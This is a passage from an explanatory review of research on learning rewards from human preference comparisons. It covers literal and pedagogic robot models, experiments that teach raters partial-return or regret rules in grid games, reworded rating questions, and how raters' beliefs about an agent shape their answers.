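A literal robot is too cautious when it learns from a pedagogic human, whose choice of the pavement does mean that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot is too confident if the human is literal and may have chosen the pavement by chance.

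Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one to make. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. The proof needs two definitions:

- A best response to a human is a robot that does at least as well with that human as any other robot would.
- An improving response to a robot is a human who does at least as well with that robot as the previous human did. This human need not be the best possible one, so the definition leaves room for irrationality.

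R0 is the best response to H0, H1 is an improving response to R0, and R1 is the best response to H1. The theorem is:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality follows from one definition:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

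In the grass example, if each robot guesses the answer it thinks more likely, both are right 100 percent of the time with the pedagogic human and 75 percent of the time with the literal human. But the pedagogic robot is certain even when it is wrong.

### A test with 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 online workers. Each worker moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the worker 2 points per tile, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The robots then inferred the reward function from the routes.

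As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, which contradicts the first inequality. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the pedagogic robot showed no advantage even with the kind of people it was designed for.

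Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two at 90 percent, so they conclude that real people also differ from the pedagogic model in unknown ways, which reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

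### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, but giving it to the pedagogic robot made no difference to the robot's accuracy. Milli and Dragan use a small example to prove that a model can even predict people better and support worse inferences. Two models agree about people with goal A but disagree about people with goal B:

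| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The data contain three people with goal A, of whom two take action 1 and one takes action 2. Of the six people with goal B, two take action 2 and four take action 3. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as model 2 does. But a program has to work from the action back to the goal, and only action 2 leaves any doubt. If the program considers both goals equally likely beforehand, model 1 gives goal B a probability of 1/2 after action 2, while model 2 gives it 2/3, which matches the data. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 1/8 with model 1 and 4/27 with model 2. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the result, but its own table gives 4/27.)

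Model 2 does better here because its error offsets another one. Goal B is actually twice as common as goal A, and a program that accounted for this would do better with model 1. But real programs contain many errors, and correcting one can stop it from offsetting another. Higher conformance therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward function, and experiments on training raters need to measure both.

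### What the theorem implies for training raters

The theorem seems to favour training people. Starting from a literal human and a literal robot, changing only the human to H1 can't lower the payoff, and changing only the robot can't raise it. Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach, perhaps with simpler robots that are easier to teach. But the result for the human is true by definition, because H1 is an improving response, which means one that does no worse. Only experiments can show whether a particular lesson produces such a response.

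Conforming to a model is also different from teaching well. A rater who conforms perfectly behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes, and so is a literal human. In the grass example, the person who always walks on permitted grass departs from the literal robot's model. Training them to choose at random would raise conformance but cut the robot's accuracy from 100 to 75 percent.

The theorem also assumes a shared payoff. Raters paid per comparison gain from working quickly, and a company may want answers that match its policy whether or not raters agree. If a lesson changes what raters value, it also changes the payoff. The robot could then learn the new values accurately and pass a test based on them.

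### When both sides adapt

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that expect people to teach. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks remain. A tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, while a low shape needs both at the side. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If the robot initially gave the low shape probability b, it now gives it probability 2b / (1 + b).

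If b is 20 percent, the new belief is only 33 percent, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Placing the first block on top wouldn't help either, so the person can't get the low shape with this robot whenever b is below a third. A pedagogic robot builds the low shape, because it assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top to remove any doubt.

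In this example, each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If people want the low shape 20 percent of the time, the four pairs average 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2 points, in the order of Milli and Dragan's ranking. Better teaching gains nothing while the robot remains literal, and a pedagogic robot loses points if people remain literal, so the full gain requires both to change. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal when each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They calculated their results without testing people, so their results don't address Milli and Dragan's finding that real teachers depart from the model.

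A robot could also help people teach it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a robot that tells its teacher what it has understood, choosing statements that correct the teacher's false beliefs about what it knows. This prepares the teacher without asking them to follow a rule for comparing options. But people's behaviour then changes as they learn, while most reward-learning methods assume that it stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) begins to remove that assumption.

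### Algorithms that assume less

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 concerns algorithms that tolerate a wrong model of how raters choose. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the curve that turns rewards into choices take any shape and trains the system without first estimating it. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) estimates only which of two behaviours is better, not by how much, so it does not require knowing the curve either. Neither method identifies whether raters judge by partial return or by regret.

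Even robust algorithms can benefit from better-prepared raters. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers several sources of answers, each of which departs from an ideal rater by a limited total amount. It gives an algorithm whose losses grow with that amount and proves that any algorithm's losses must grow in the same way. If the ideal rater represents what people value, training raters to be closer to it would help even the best algorithm. But if the ideal is only the designer's preferred way of answering, a rater's sincere disagreement would count as an error under the same mathematics.

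## Experiments that teach raters a preference model

A lesson for raters is worth giving only if it changes how they answer and the program then learns a better reward from the new answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported three experiments on people in January 2025, and the version that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 adds two more. Three of the five test whether displayed figures or lessons can move people towards a preference model. (The other two change only the question that people answer.)

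### The game and the measures

Every participant in these three experiments first learned the delivery game from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. The game's full set of rewards is:

- +50 for reaching the destination, which ends the trip
- −50 for hitting a sheep, which also ends the trip
- −1 for each square of plain road and −2 for each square of brick
- +1 for a coin and −1 for a roadblock, added to the value of the road beneath

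Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but a coin at best cancels the cost of driving onto its square, so driving in circles over coins earns nothing. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is, but the fuel cost still applies.

Participants learned these values by driving on practice maps, each of which taught one or two of them. The program that later learned a reward from the answers did not have this information.

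Because the game is deterministic, regret here also stands for change in expected return. In each experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. They tried to move one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and left the third alone as a control.

They measured the effect in three ways. The first was the loss when they gave the preference model the true rewards, multiplied by whichever constant fitted the answers best. The second was the share of answers predicted by a "noiseless" version of the model, which always picks the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret and so does not depend on the logistic curve. The third was how well a van drives after a program learns a reward from the answers.

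The table gives the second measure for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Preference model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lesson, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lesson, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
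| Lesson, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

### Displaying the figures

In the first experiment, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. One group saw each path's score and how much each kind of reward contributed to it. Another group saw the best score possible from the start of the path, the best score still possible after the path's moves, and the difference between the two, which is the regret and was labeled "opportunity cost" on the screen. The control group saw only the paths.

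No one told the participants to use the figures. All three groups had seen the same kinds of figures while learning to drive, so they differed only in what the screen displayed when they made their choices. Even so, the share of answers that matched partial return rose by 27 percentage points, and the share that matched regret rose by 20. The loss also fell significantly for both models. The control group's answers depended on where a path ended as well as on the rewards along it, but the endpoint had much less influence on people who saw the path's partial return.

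These gains are probably overestimates, because the groups judged different mixes of pairs. In some pairs, one van reached the destination or a sheep in fewer than three moves. Such pairs made up 46 percent of the answers in the partial-return group, 41 percent in the regret group and 21 percent in the control group. These pairs may well be easier to judge, since reaching the destination is worth far more than anything else in the game.

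A rough calculation suggests that the mix can't explain the whole effect. If every answer about these pairs matched the preference model in all three groups, the figures in the table would imply that agreement on the remaining pairs rose from 35 to 54 percent for partial return and from 44 to 59 percent for regret. These gains are still large, given that the intervention only displayed a few numbers on a screen.

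The control group also seems to consist of the participants from the 2022 study. Both have 50 people, including those who judged only the pairs with early endings, and both have 375 answers about those pairs. If they are the same people, the control group's preference for regret over partial return doesn't independently confirm the 2022 finding. The control groups in the two lesson experiments do support that finding, since their answers also matched regret more often than partial return.

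Designers could not use this method in practice, because they would need to know the reward function to display the figures, and they collect answers to learn that function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that people will change how they choose without being explicitly told to, although putting a number beside each path may suggest what the researchers want.

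### The lesson step by step

The second experiment used a method that needs no figures on the screen during the real questions. People recruited through the research platform Prolific learned a rule for comparing paths and then applied it without help. The lesson in partial return had seven steps:

1. Participants drove on practice maps while the screen displayed the "score so far", which was the lesson's name for partial return.
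2. They calculated the score so far for three paths, received feedback, and drove on more maps.
3. They compared six pairs of paths without any guidance on how to choose.
4. They learned the rule that the better path is the one with the higher score so far, and followed a detailed example.
5. They compared six more pairs. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and why one path was better.
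6. They learned how not to choose. For example, they should not pick a path because it might lead to a higher score later. They then compared another six pairs with feedback.
7. They drove on the map used for the real questions and compared 50 pairs of paths from it, without feedback. The question each time was "which path has the highest score so far?"

The lesson in regret followed the same plan but covered more. Participants first learned the score so far, then the "biggest possible score increase", the most the van could still earn after the path. Adding the two gives the "biggest possible final score". Participants calculated the increase and the final score for three paths, and the rule was to choose the path whose biggest possible final score was higher. They did not need to subtract the value of the starting square, because both paths in a pair began on the same one.

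The two rules can conflict, as in the earlier example of a van four moves from its goal. Path A, the detour for coins, has the higher score so far (−1 against −3), so someone who has learned the partial-return rule should choose it. Someone who has learned the regret rule should choose Path B, the direct route, because it has the higher possible final score (46 against 44). The practice pairs included conflicts like this one, pairs on which both rules agreed, and pairs with equal scores so far. Both groups practiced on the same pairs and differed only in which answers counted as correct.

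The control group learned the game and the meaning of "score so far", but no rule for choosing, and was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Each of the three groups had ten people, who collectively judged 500 pairs. The pairs were the same for every group, which avoids the uneven mix of the first experiment.

### How the answers changed

After the partial-return lesson, 75.5 percent of answers matched partial return, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. After the regret lesson, 75.4 percent matched regret, compared with 68.8 percent in the control group. The regret lesson made less difference because people who had no lesson already matched regret much more often than partial return.

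Comparing the two lessons with each other is more informative than comparing them with the control group. The control group took about half as long to complete the study, so taught participants might have answered differently just because they had practiced more. But the two lessons had similar exercises and shifted people's answers in different directions. The partial-return lesson made answers fit regret worse than the control group's did, which more practice or greater care would not explain.

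Even so, about a quarter of the answers broke the rule, although the question named the figure to compare. Practice scores did not predict who would follow the rule later, so a designer could not have used them to select the most reliable raters. In the regret group, the correlation between following the rule on the last six practice pairs and following it on the real ones was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten people. In the partial-return group, all ten people followed the rule on the same number of those practice pairs, so the correlation is undefined.

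The small number of people also weakens the statistical results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose 500 pairs because datasets of that size from the first experiment clearly distinguished the influenced groups from the control group. But their tests treat every answer as independent evidence, and 50 answers from one person are less informative than single answers from 50 people, because someone who misunderstands the rule may get many pairs wrong in the same way.

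Suppose that a tenth of the variation in whether answers follow the rule comes from differences between people. Then 500 answers from ten people would contain about as much information as 85 independent answers. With 85 answers in each group, chance alone would still be unlikely to produce the 22-point gain from the partial-return lesson, but it could plausibly produce the 7-point gain from the regret lesson.

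Some of the reported p-values also look wrong. For the noiseless regret model, the paper gives 0.0025, but the same test on the reported percentages and numbers of answers gives roughly 0.025. For partial return in the new game, the appendix gives 0.049, while the summary table marks the result as significant at the 0.01 level. A rise from 60 to 86 percent with nearly 500 answers in each group should give a p-value far smaller than 0.049 or 0.01. These errors do not all favour the researchers' hypothesis, and they matter less than having only ten people in each group.

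### Who the researchers excluded

After the 50 real questions, participants took a short test on the game. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6, and anyone who had ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep to one that did not. They then recruited replacements until each group had ten people. The number excluded differed sharply between groups:

| Group | Recruited | Excluded | Kept |
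|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Partial-return lesson | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Regret lesson | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of an experiment, but excluding people at the end can undo this. The analysis kept almost everyone who took the regret lesson, but only the half of the control group who understood the game without extra help. If that half was unusually able or attentive, the comparison would understate the regret lesson's effect. With so few people, some of the difference in exclusions could also be due to chance.

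The test may have favoured the regret group. Two of its six questions asked whether it can ever be a good choice to hit a roadblock or drive on brick. The correct answer is yes, because the best route may cross a square that lowers the score. People who had practised working out the highest possible final score had better reason to know this than people who had practised adding up the score so far.

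The rule about sheep raises conformance in every group. Choosing to hit a sheep goes against both partial return and regret, so excluding people who did it removes answers that neither model can predict. The figures therefore describe raters who passed a screening test, not everyone who took the lesson. We don't know how many people the researchers excluded from the first experiment, because they lost the data in a data management error.

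### Did people learn the rule or the reward?

The lessons might have worked by teaching people the game's rewards more thoroughly. Someone who remembers that brick subtracts 2 points will judge paths more accurately under any preference model. In that case, the experiment would show only that raters answer better when they understand the task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two replies. First, they used the test at the end to remove people who did not understand the rewards. Second, if one lesson had taught the rewards better, the preferences of the people who took it should have fitted both preference models better than the other groups' preferences did. Instead, each preference model best fitted the group that had been taught it. They accept that the lessons may have affected how well people knew the rewards, but expect the effect to be small.

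The second reply is convincing for the partial-return lesson, since the preferences of people who took that lesson fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did. It is weaker for the regret lesson, because the preferences of people who took that lesson fitted both models better than the control group's did. We would expect this if they had learned the rewards more thoroughly, and the low number of exclusions in the regret group is also consistent with that explanation.

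The same pattern could have other causes. The score so far is part of the biggest possible final score, so people in the regret group had practiced calculating both. They may also have answered more consistently, which would improve the fit of any preference model that usually agreed with them. The experiment gives good evidence that people can learn to choose by partial return, but it's less clear how much of the regret lesson's modest effect came from the rule itself.

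### Applying the rule in a new game

Both lessons used a game whose rewards the researchers already knew, because a program needs the right answer to correct someone's arithmetic. In practice, designers would have to teach raters on a task like this and hope they applied the rule to another task whose rewards were unknown. The third experiment tested this with 30 new participants.

The lessons were the same as before, but participants then learned a second game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Reaching Earth earned 50 points, and the worst ending lost 100. An ordinary move lost 5 points and a move through an asteroid field lost 15, while gold nuggets added 3 points and space junk took away 1. The control group also learned both games, so all groups had the same number of games to remember.

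The partial-return rule carried over well. It predicted 86.3 percent of the answers from people who had learned it, against 60.0 percent in the control group. Conformance was even higher than in the delivery game, perhaps because the larger differences between rewards made it easier to see which path scored higher. The regret lesson had no such effect, with 72.6 percent of answers matching regret, against 72.9 percent in the control group.

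Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game tired people out. They asked participants to rate their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | Partial-return lesson | Regret lesson |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at determining the figure? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
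| How often did you agree with the rule? (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the earlier experiment, where people stayed in the delivery game, the two lessons did not differ significantly on focus or confidence. This supports the idea that combining regret with a new game caused the difficulty.

But a rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so the answers show at most mild fatigue. The lower confidence in calculating regret seems more important. In the space game, a person can apply the partial-return rule by adding up the rewards from three moves. The regret rule also requires them to find the best route from the end of each path, and they could fail at this without being tired, because they have only just seen the map and learned the rewards.

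The regret lesson also had less room to help, because the control group already agreed with regret on nearly three-quarters of the pairs. The researchers say that the control group followed regret more closely than the taught group followed partial return. That may be true of the loss, but the noiseless regret model predicted 72.9 percent of the control group's answers, while the noiseless partial return model predicted 86.3 percent of the taught group's.

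Untrained people seem to follow regret roughly by intuition, and calculating it may interfere with this intuition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest, but have not tested, teaching people to judge regret quickly by feel instead of calculating it. Such a lesson might also be more practical for real raters, who usually have no numbers to calculate with.

Even the new game was a fairly easy test of transfer. It had the same structure as the first game, with a grid, a destination and penalties for each move, and participants again learned its rewards before answering. They also answered straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test whether raters would still follow the rule a week later.

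### What the program learned

The researchers used the 2022 study's method to test whether better conformance led to better learned rewards. They learned rewards from training sets of various sizes and scored the resulting driving by the true reward. A score of 1 is the best possible driving, and they counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

| Experiment | Program and answers based on | Near-optimal driving compared with control |
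|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Partial return | More often |
| Figures displayed | Regret | More often |
| Lesson, same game | Partial return | Less often |
| Lesson, same game | Regret | More often |
| Lesson, new game | Partial return | More often |
| Lesson, new game | Regret | More often |

In the first experiment, answers from people who saw each path's partial return led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers at every training set size except the largest, where the two groups did equally well. Showing partial returns thus seemed to reduce the number of answers the program needed. But pairs with early endings, which a program that assumes partial return particularly needs, made up more than twice as large a share of this group's pairs as of the control group's, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of pairs.

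In the second experiment, the partial-return lesson raised conformance by 22 points, yet a program that assumed partial return learned worse rewards from the taught group than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem that affects partial return when too few paths end early. They had chosen pairs to avoid this problem in the first experiment, but in the second they mostly used random paths to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a path that ended early.

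To check this explanation, they added 50 synthetic pairs to each group's data. In each pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. A program that knew the true rewards supplied the answers, following the partial-return model. Near-optimal driving then became more common for every group and every size of training set.

This shows that missing pairs were at least part of the problem, but not that the lesson helped once those pairs were added, because the extra pairs also improved the control group's results. Designers couldn't copy the repair exactly, since they don't know the true rewards, but they could make sure that raters see enough pairs in which one path ends early. For a program that assumes partial return, choosing suitable pairs may matter more than teaching people how to judge them.

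The missing pairs also don't explain why the control group did better, since it judged the same 500 pairs. More surprisingly, a program that assumed partial return could learn good rewards from people who had taken the regret lesson. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the program may have learned the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues had shown can work as a reward. But the advantage of a move depends on where the van is, and in the delivery game that Knox and colleagues designed, the program could learn only a weight for each of six features, such as coins or brick. It could not have represented the advantage exactly, so the result still needs an explanation.

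In the new game, both lessons led to near-optimal driving more often than in the control group, even though the regret lesson had not increased conformance. Across the two lesson experiments, then, the learned reward improved in one case without any gain in conformance and got worse in another even though conformance improved. Better prediction also did not bring better inference in Milli and Dragan's small example, although the cause here may be different.

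The evidence on learned rewards is also less precise than the evidence on conformance. The researchers compared curves on a graph and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. They repeated the analysis with ten random splits of the answers, but every split used answers from the same ten people in each group. Other participants might have produced a different ranking, especially where the curves were close.

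The paper's conclusion that all of the training led to better learned rewards overstates the results. Three of the four lessons led to better rewards, but the summary table marks the partial-return lesson in the delivery game as having the opposite effect. The researchers attribute this to identifiability in a note beneath the table.

### Following a rule and expressing a preference

In the lesson experiments, the control group said which path they preferred, while people who had learned a rule said which path had the higher score so far or the higher possible final score. A participant could answer a question about scores correctly and still prefer the other path, so we can't tell whether the lessons changed how people form preferences or only taught them to follow an instruction.

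Two more groups would help to separate these effects. One would take the lesson but then answer "Which path do you prefer?" If they followed the rule, the lesson must have affected how they expressed a preference. The other group would skip the lesson but answer the question about the score so far. If they did as well as the people who had taken the lesson, a clear instruction would have been enough. The first experiment comes closer to testing preferences, because all of its groups answered the same question.

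The distinction may not matter for some purposes. A program that assumes partial return only needs raters to identify which path has the higher partial return, whether or not they sincerely prefer that path. But their answers are then better described as measurements than as preferences, so it would be misleading for developers to say that their system had learned what people prefer.

The participants' opinions suggest that the difference was real. After the lesson in the delivery game, they rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, which is close to the middle of the scale. The partial-return lesson therefore changed people's answers most, even though they agreed with its rule least. They did not seem to resent the lesson, since they rated its explanations 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness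 on average, compared with 6.4 for the regret lesson.

Participants probably rejected the partial-return rule when a path had a higher score so far but left the van in a worse position. They could disagree with the rule and still want the van to finish with as many points as possible, so in that sense the lesson did what the researchers intended.

But the experiments could not have detected a change in people's values. The researchers assigned the rewards and judged every learned reward against them. Participants had no personal reason to care whether a van avoided brick, and their pay was fixed. A game about coins and roadblocks would not show whether a lesson leads people to neglect something they do care about, such as honesty in a chatbot's answer.

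For the same reason, we don't know whether people can apply these rules to their own values. Participants could work out that three moves over plain road lost 3 points. A rater who compares two chatbot answers about a friend's illness has no agreed number of points for kindness or accuracy, and no program can tell them whether they added these up correctly. They would have to learn the rule on a task with known rewards and then apply it to values they have never put into numbers, which is a much larger step than moving from a van to a spaceship.

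## Experiments that change the question or what raters know

Designers have options that take less effort than lessons, such as rewording the question, showing raters what the system being trained can do, or explaining that their answers will train an AI. Experiments suggest that each of these can change how people answer, though none teaches a rule for choosing.

### Rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of wording in the delivery game. Participants learned the game in the same way as the control group in the lesson experiments, then compared 50 pairs of paths. Each of the three groups answered a different question:

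- Control group: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial-return group: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret group: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers proposed wordings for the question themselves and chose one by ranked vote. One wording they rejected asked which path would be better if the task ended after it. That wording is closer to the definition of partial return than the one they chose, so the chosen question may not have been the most effective.

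Each group had nine people because the researchers struggled to find a tenth person in the regret group who could pass the comprehension test. They excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited. The exclusion rates were similar across groups (50 to 59 percent), unlike in the first lesson experiment, so the groups are easier to compare. But the results describe only the minority of recruits who passed the screening.

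A second experiment, with ten people in each group, added tunnels with random exits to the game so that regret and change in expected return could differ. Going through a tunnel added no fuel cost and was a good decision far from the destination but a bad one close to it. The researchers kept the question about decision-making to target the regret preference model, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to target the one based on change in expected return.

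The table shows the share of answers that matched the noiseless version of each preference model.

| Game | Reworded question | Preference model | Control group | Reworded question group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chance | Better immediate outcomes | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Without chance | Better decision-making | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| With tunnels | Prefer to start with | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
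| With tunnels | Better decision-making | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Only the first change, asking about immediate outcomes, had a statistically significant effect. It raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, about half as much as the lesson had. But if a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people, as assumed earlier, each group's answers contain about as much information as 75 independent ones, and chance could plausibly produce a 10-point gain. People who answered this question also still considered where a path ended, so they did not read "immediate outcomes" as strictly as the researchers intended.

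The question about decision-making did not have the intended effect in either game. The loss under the regret model fell slightly, but so did the share of matching answers, and none of these changes was significant. The paper's summary table wrongly marks the share as having risen in the game without chance. As with the regret lesson, there was less room for improvement. People may also have understood good decision-making differently from the researchers. For example, someone who thinks good decisions are cautious might mark down a van for entering a tunnel even when the risk was worth taking.

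### A question that moved answers the wrong way

The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make people consider both the rewards along a path and the van's final position. The question had little effect on agreement with change in expected return, but it significantly improved the fit of the regret model, which was the target of the question about decision-making. The regret model even fitted these answers slightly better than the answers of people asked about decision-making.

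The effect may arise because people who imagine starting on a path judge it as a plan, before they know where the van will come out of the tunnel. That is close to judging by regret, which ignores luck. But the researchers did not predict this effect, and they report two different p-values for it, below 0.05 in the main text and below 0.01 in an appendix. Each group had only ten people, so the effect needs to be replicated before anyone uses the question for this purpose.

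The control group's answers also provide some evidence on whether untrained people judge by regret or by change in expected return, which the game without chance could not reveal. Change in expected return matched 67.8 percent of their answers and regret matched 65.9 percent, a difference too small to settle the question.

The learned rewards did not closely follow the changes in conformance. In the game without chance, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question, although the one about decision-making had not measurably changed conformance. In the game with tunnels, asking which path people preferred to start with also led to better driving. Asking about decision-making helped only when the program had more answers to learn from; with fewer, it made no difference or did harm. As in the lesson experiments, the researchers judged these results from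 graphs, without testing their significance.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also answer differently because they disagree about what the system will be able to do. Dandekar gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that makes mistakes may go over the edge.

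Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10 points, arriving by the inland road is worth 6, and a fall loses 20. A rater who expects the car to fall 5 percent of the time values the cliff road at 8.5 points and prefers it. A rater who expects a fall 20 percent of the time values it at 4 points and prefers the inland road. Both raters have the same values and reason correctly from their beliefs, but a program that assumes they share one belief will infer different rewards from their answers.

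Dandekar proposes a preference model that includes this belief. It uses the logistic formula with the following score, leaving out discounting:

score of a segment = the sum, over every action in the segment, of Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)

Q_b and V_b are like the Q and V in the definition of regret, except that they are based on the behaviour the rater expects from the agent instead of the best possible behaviour. If the rater expects perfect behaviour, the score is negative regret, so the regret model is a special case in which every rater has that expectation.

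The rater in Marklund and Van Roy's example misunderstood the environment, whereas a rater in the cliff example can know exactly where the road goes and still misjudge the driver.

### A video that changed people's answers

To test whether such beliefs affect answers, Dandekar recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw no video. Everyone read that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, and people in the two video groups also described the skills they thought the car needed to learn.

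Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, and the clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. In one clip, the car drove faster by doing something that could go wrong if it made a mistake, such as overtaking a slow vehicle. In the other, it drove more cautiously, for example by staying behind the slow vehicle.

After attention checks, 146 people remained. The researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group, and analysed only the answers that people marked as extremely confident. People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving significantly more than people who saw the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the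 other was. The control group fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so we can't tell which video had more influence.

The result shows that a short video can change people's preferences between unrelated clips. It is weaker evidence that the video did this by changing their beliefs about the car's ability. The language model GPT-4 did rate the comments people wrote after the crash video as less confident in the car. But a crash could also remind people how much they care about safety, and they would then choose cautious driving even if they trusted the car. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show everyone the same crash and tell only some participants that the car in it used different software from the one they would judge.

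The analysis also excluded the 44 percent of participants who failed the attention checks, and the confidence rule removed further answers after people had seen the videos. If a video affected how confident people felt, it also affected which answers the researchers counted.

### Which beliefs raters ought to hold

Dandekar argues that raters should hold whatever belief about the agent's behaviour leads to the best trained agent, given the pairs they will judge. If the agent can learn any behaviour and raters give unlimited answers without mistakes, the best belief is that the agent will behave perfectly. If the agent has limits that training can't remove, the best belief is closer to what it can achieve.

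Dandekar also proves a limit on how much a mistaken belief can reduce performance:

loss in performance ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the rater's error about the value of one action, compared with the ideal belief, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each later step counts. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower the agent's total by at most 10 points, because the agent might repeat the bad action at every step. The proof covers segments with a single action, raters who always answer according to their beliefs, and an agent whose choices agree with every answer.

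Dandekar extends the result to several errors by using the largest one, but the resulting limit appears too low. A rater who overrates a bad action by 1 point and underrates a good one by 1 point can choose an action almost 2 points worse. The limit should therefore be at least twice as high.

In a simulation of how the theory might work in practice, an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal worth 200 points. Landing on either of two cliff squares lost it 200 points. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, regardless of what it learned. Simulated raters compared its paths based on how large they assumed that share was. The table gives the trained agent's average score, with later rewards counting for less.

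| Random moves assumed by the rater | Agent makes 0% at random | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The accurate belief gave the best score for three of the four agents. For the agent that made 10 percent of its moves at random, assuming no random moves scored better. Dandekar is right that assuming a perfect agent is often a mistake, but in this grid that assumption never scored more than about 1 point below the best belief. Underestimating the perfect agent lowered its score by as much as 6 points. A rater who knew nothing about the agent would have done best to assume it was perfect.

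Dandekar suggests two ways to improve raters' beliefs. Developers can tell raters about the system's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, though raters may need technical knowledge to use this information. Developers can also train the system in stages and regularly show raters how it currently behaves.

The second suggestion could mislead raters. The ideal belief concerns the system's performance after training, but early in training the system will probably perform much worse than it eventually could. Raters who treat early clips as a forecast might reward caution that a capable system doesn't need. If developers show such clips, they should probably also explain how much they expect the system to improve.

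### People who know they are training an AI

Participants in the driving study all knew their answers would help a machine learn. Experiments with a bargaining game suggest that knowing this can change how people behave.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

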